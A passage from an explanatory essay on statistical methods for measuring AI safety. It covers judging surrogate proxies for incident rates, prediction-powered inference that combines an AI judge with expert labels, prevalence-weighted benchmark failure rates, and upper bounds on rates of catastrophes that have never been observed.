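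The threshold also depends on the size of the new trial. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* gives threshold hazard ratios from 0.46 for relatively small trials to 0.66 for large ones, because a large trial can detect a smaller gain in survival.

An AI developer could plot the change in the proxy against the change in the incident rate, with one point per release. Williams and colleagues list 27 such changes, for nine categories over three releases. A line fitted to the logarithms of their figures has an R² of 0.36. The simulated rate would have to fall about ninefold before the 95 percent band ruled out an unchanged or rising production rate. Without one case, in which the simulated rate for self-harm fell from 7.3 to 1.3 while the production rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0, the threshold would be about 3.5-fold. These thresholds are rough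 because the 27 changes were neither independent nor randomized. Still, a developer who saw a simulated rate drop from 12 to 9 would have little reason to expect fewer incidents.

### When correlation is the right criterion

A developer can also combine the proxy with a limited number of measurements of the true outcome, instead of relying on the proxy alone. In that case, correlation is the criterion that matters.

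Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's replies are unsafe. An AI judge can label 100,000 replies cheaply but is biased, while human experts are reliable but can label only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimate = ȳₙ + λ × (f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

Here ȳₙ is the experts' average label on n replies, f̄ₙ is the judge's average on the same replies, and f̄_N is its average on N others. The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. If the judge scores replies 13 points too high, both of its averages are about 13 points too high, and the bias cancels in the difference between them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels and λ = 1, the estimate is unbiased however few labels there are.

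The judge helps by reducing random error. With σ for the standard deviation of the experts' labels, s for that of the judge's, and ρ for their correlation across replies, the variance of the estimate is

σ²/n + λ²·s²·(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ·ρ·σ·s/n

The best weight is λ = (ρσ/s) × N/(N + n). Substituting it gives

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

The first factor is the variance from the experts' labels alone. The judge reduces this variance by at most the fraction ρ², and by nearly that much when N is much larger than n. The reduction does not depend on the judge's bias or scale.

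Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method with GLIDE, their open-source library. They used 568 conversations from the R-Judge benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Experts had marked about 52.5 percent of the conversations as risky, and the judge marked 65.5 percent. The two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.59.

The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the risk rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. Intervals from the judge alone missed the true rate even at the 95 percent level. Intervals that combined the judge with the 100 labels contained the true rate about as often as they should. At the 90 percent level, they were 16 to 20 percent narrower than intervals from the labels alone, which is equivalent to having 143 to 157 labels instead of 100. The formula gives about 140 for the simplest version,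 and the other versions also choose more carefully which conversations the experts read.

The result depends heavily on the weight λ, which is best set at about 0.5 for these figures. With λ = 1, the formula makes the 100 labels equivalent to only about 102, because the judge's random errors nearly cancel its contribution.

The same judge would be a poor proxy by itself. A developer who had set a limit of 60 percent would have blocked a system that met it, because the judge's figure was 65.5 percent.

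Correlation is the right criterion only if it is measured across individual replies, not across models. The replies that experts label must also come from the same population as those the judge scores. Merad and colleagues say this is the assumption most often violated in practice, typically because the labels are older. Before a release, experts can only label simulated replies, so the method corrects for the judge's errors but not for the difference between simulation and production.

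Rare misbehavior is harder to measure. At 20 incidents per 100,000 replies, a random sample of 1,000 replies contains no incidents 82 percent of the time, which leaves almost nothing to correct the judge with. The experts would need to read more of the replies that the judge is unsure about. GLIDE supports this and corrects for the uneven sampling.

### Weighting scores by prevalence

A benchmark score is a failure rate on the benchmark's own prompts. To estimate how often users will encounter a failure, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful prompts in a category that a model doesn't refuse by the share of real queries in that category. They take refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from WildChat. The figures below are for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

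| Category | Benchmark prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

On the benchmark, sexual content looks only slightly worse than violence and extremism. After weighting, it is almost ten times as common.

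The weighting preserves the ranking of models within a category but can change it for totals, although Yu and colleagues write that the ranking is preserved. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85 percent of the prompts across these four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83 percent. But the weighted figures add up to about 2,000 failures per 100,000 queries for Opus and 1,370 for Llama, because Opus refused less of the sexual content. A developer who ranked the two by average refusal would pick Opus, the model with more expected failures.

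The calculation assumes that a model fails on real queries as often as on benchmark prompts in the same category, which is doubtful if the prompts are unusually hard or blunt. Yu and colleagues also treat all failures as equally bad, so sexual content dominates the total. They don't offer the numbers as precise estimates.

Accounting for severity and the number of users can change the comparison between models again. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59 percent of teenagers and Claude 3 percent. Per conversation, the burden was about 1.5 times as large for Claude Sonnet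 5. A health service deciding where to offer help should use the total burden, while a school choosing a chatbot should use the burden per conversation.

### Catastrophes nobody has observed

For the worst outcomes, every past model may have a count of zero, in which case neither criterion can help a developer choose a proxy. The correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero) for every proxy. A proxy that always forecasts zero has an absolute error of zero, but this is no evidence that it could detect a dangerous model.

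A run of conversations without a catastrophe does put an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent conversations contain no catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a developer sees no catastrophes in n conversations, the 95% upper limit on the catastrophe rate is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n, when n is large. One million clean conversations therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million. If the released model then has a billion conversations, a rate at that limit would produce about 3,000 catastrophes. To show that a failure happens less than once in ten million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million clean ones. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every catastrophe in the sample. If it catches only half, the limit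 doubles to 6/n.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a filter could pick out the 1 percent of conversations in which a given catastrophe is possible. If a million conversations from that group produced no catastrophe, that would bound the rate at 3 in a million within the group and 3 in 100 million overall. The gain depends entirely on the filter, because the test would miss any catastrophe among the other 99 percent. Williams and colleagues add that old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a capability only the new model has. In that case, replaying more of them would not make the bound more trustworthy.
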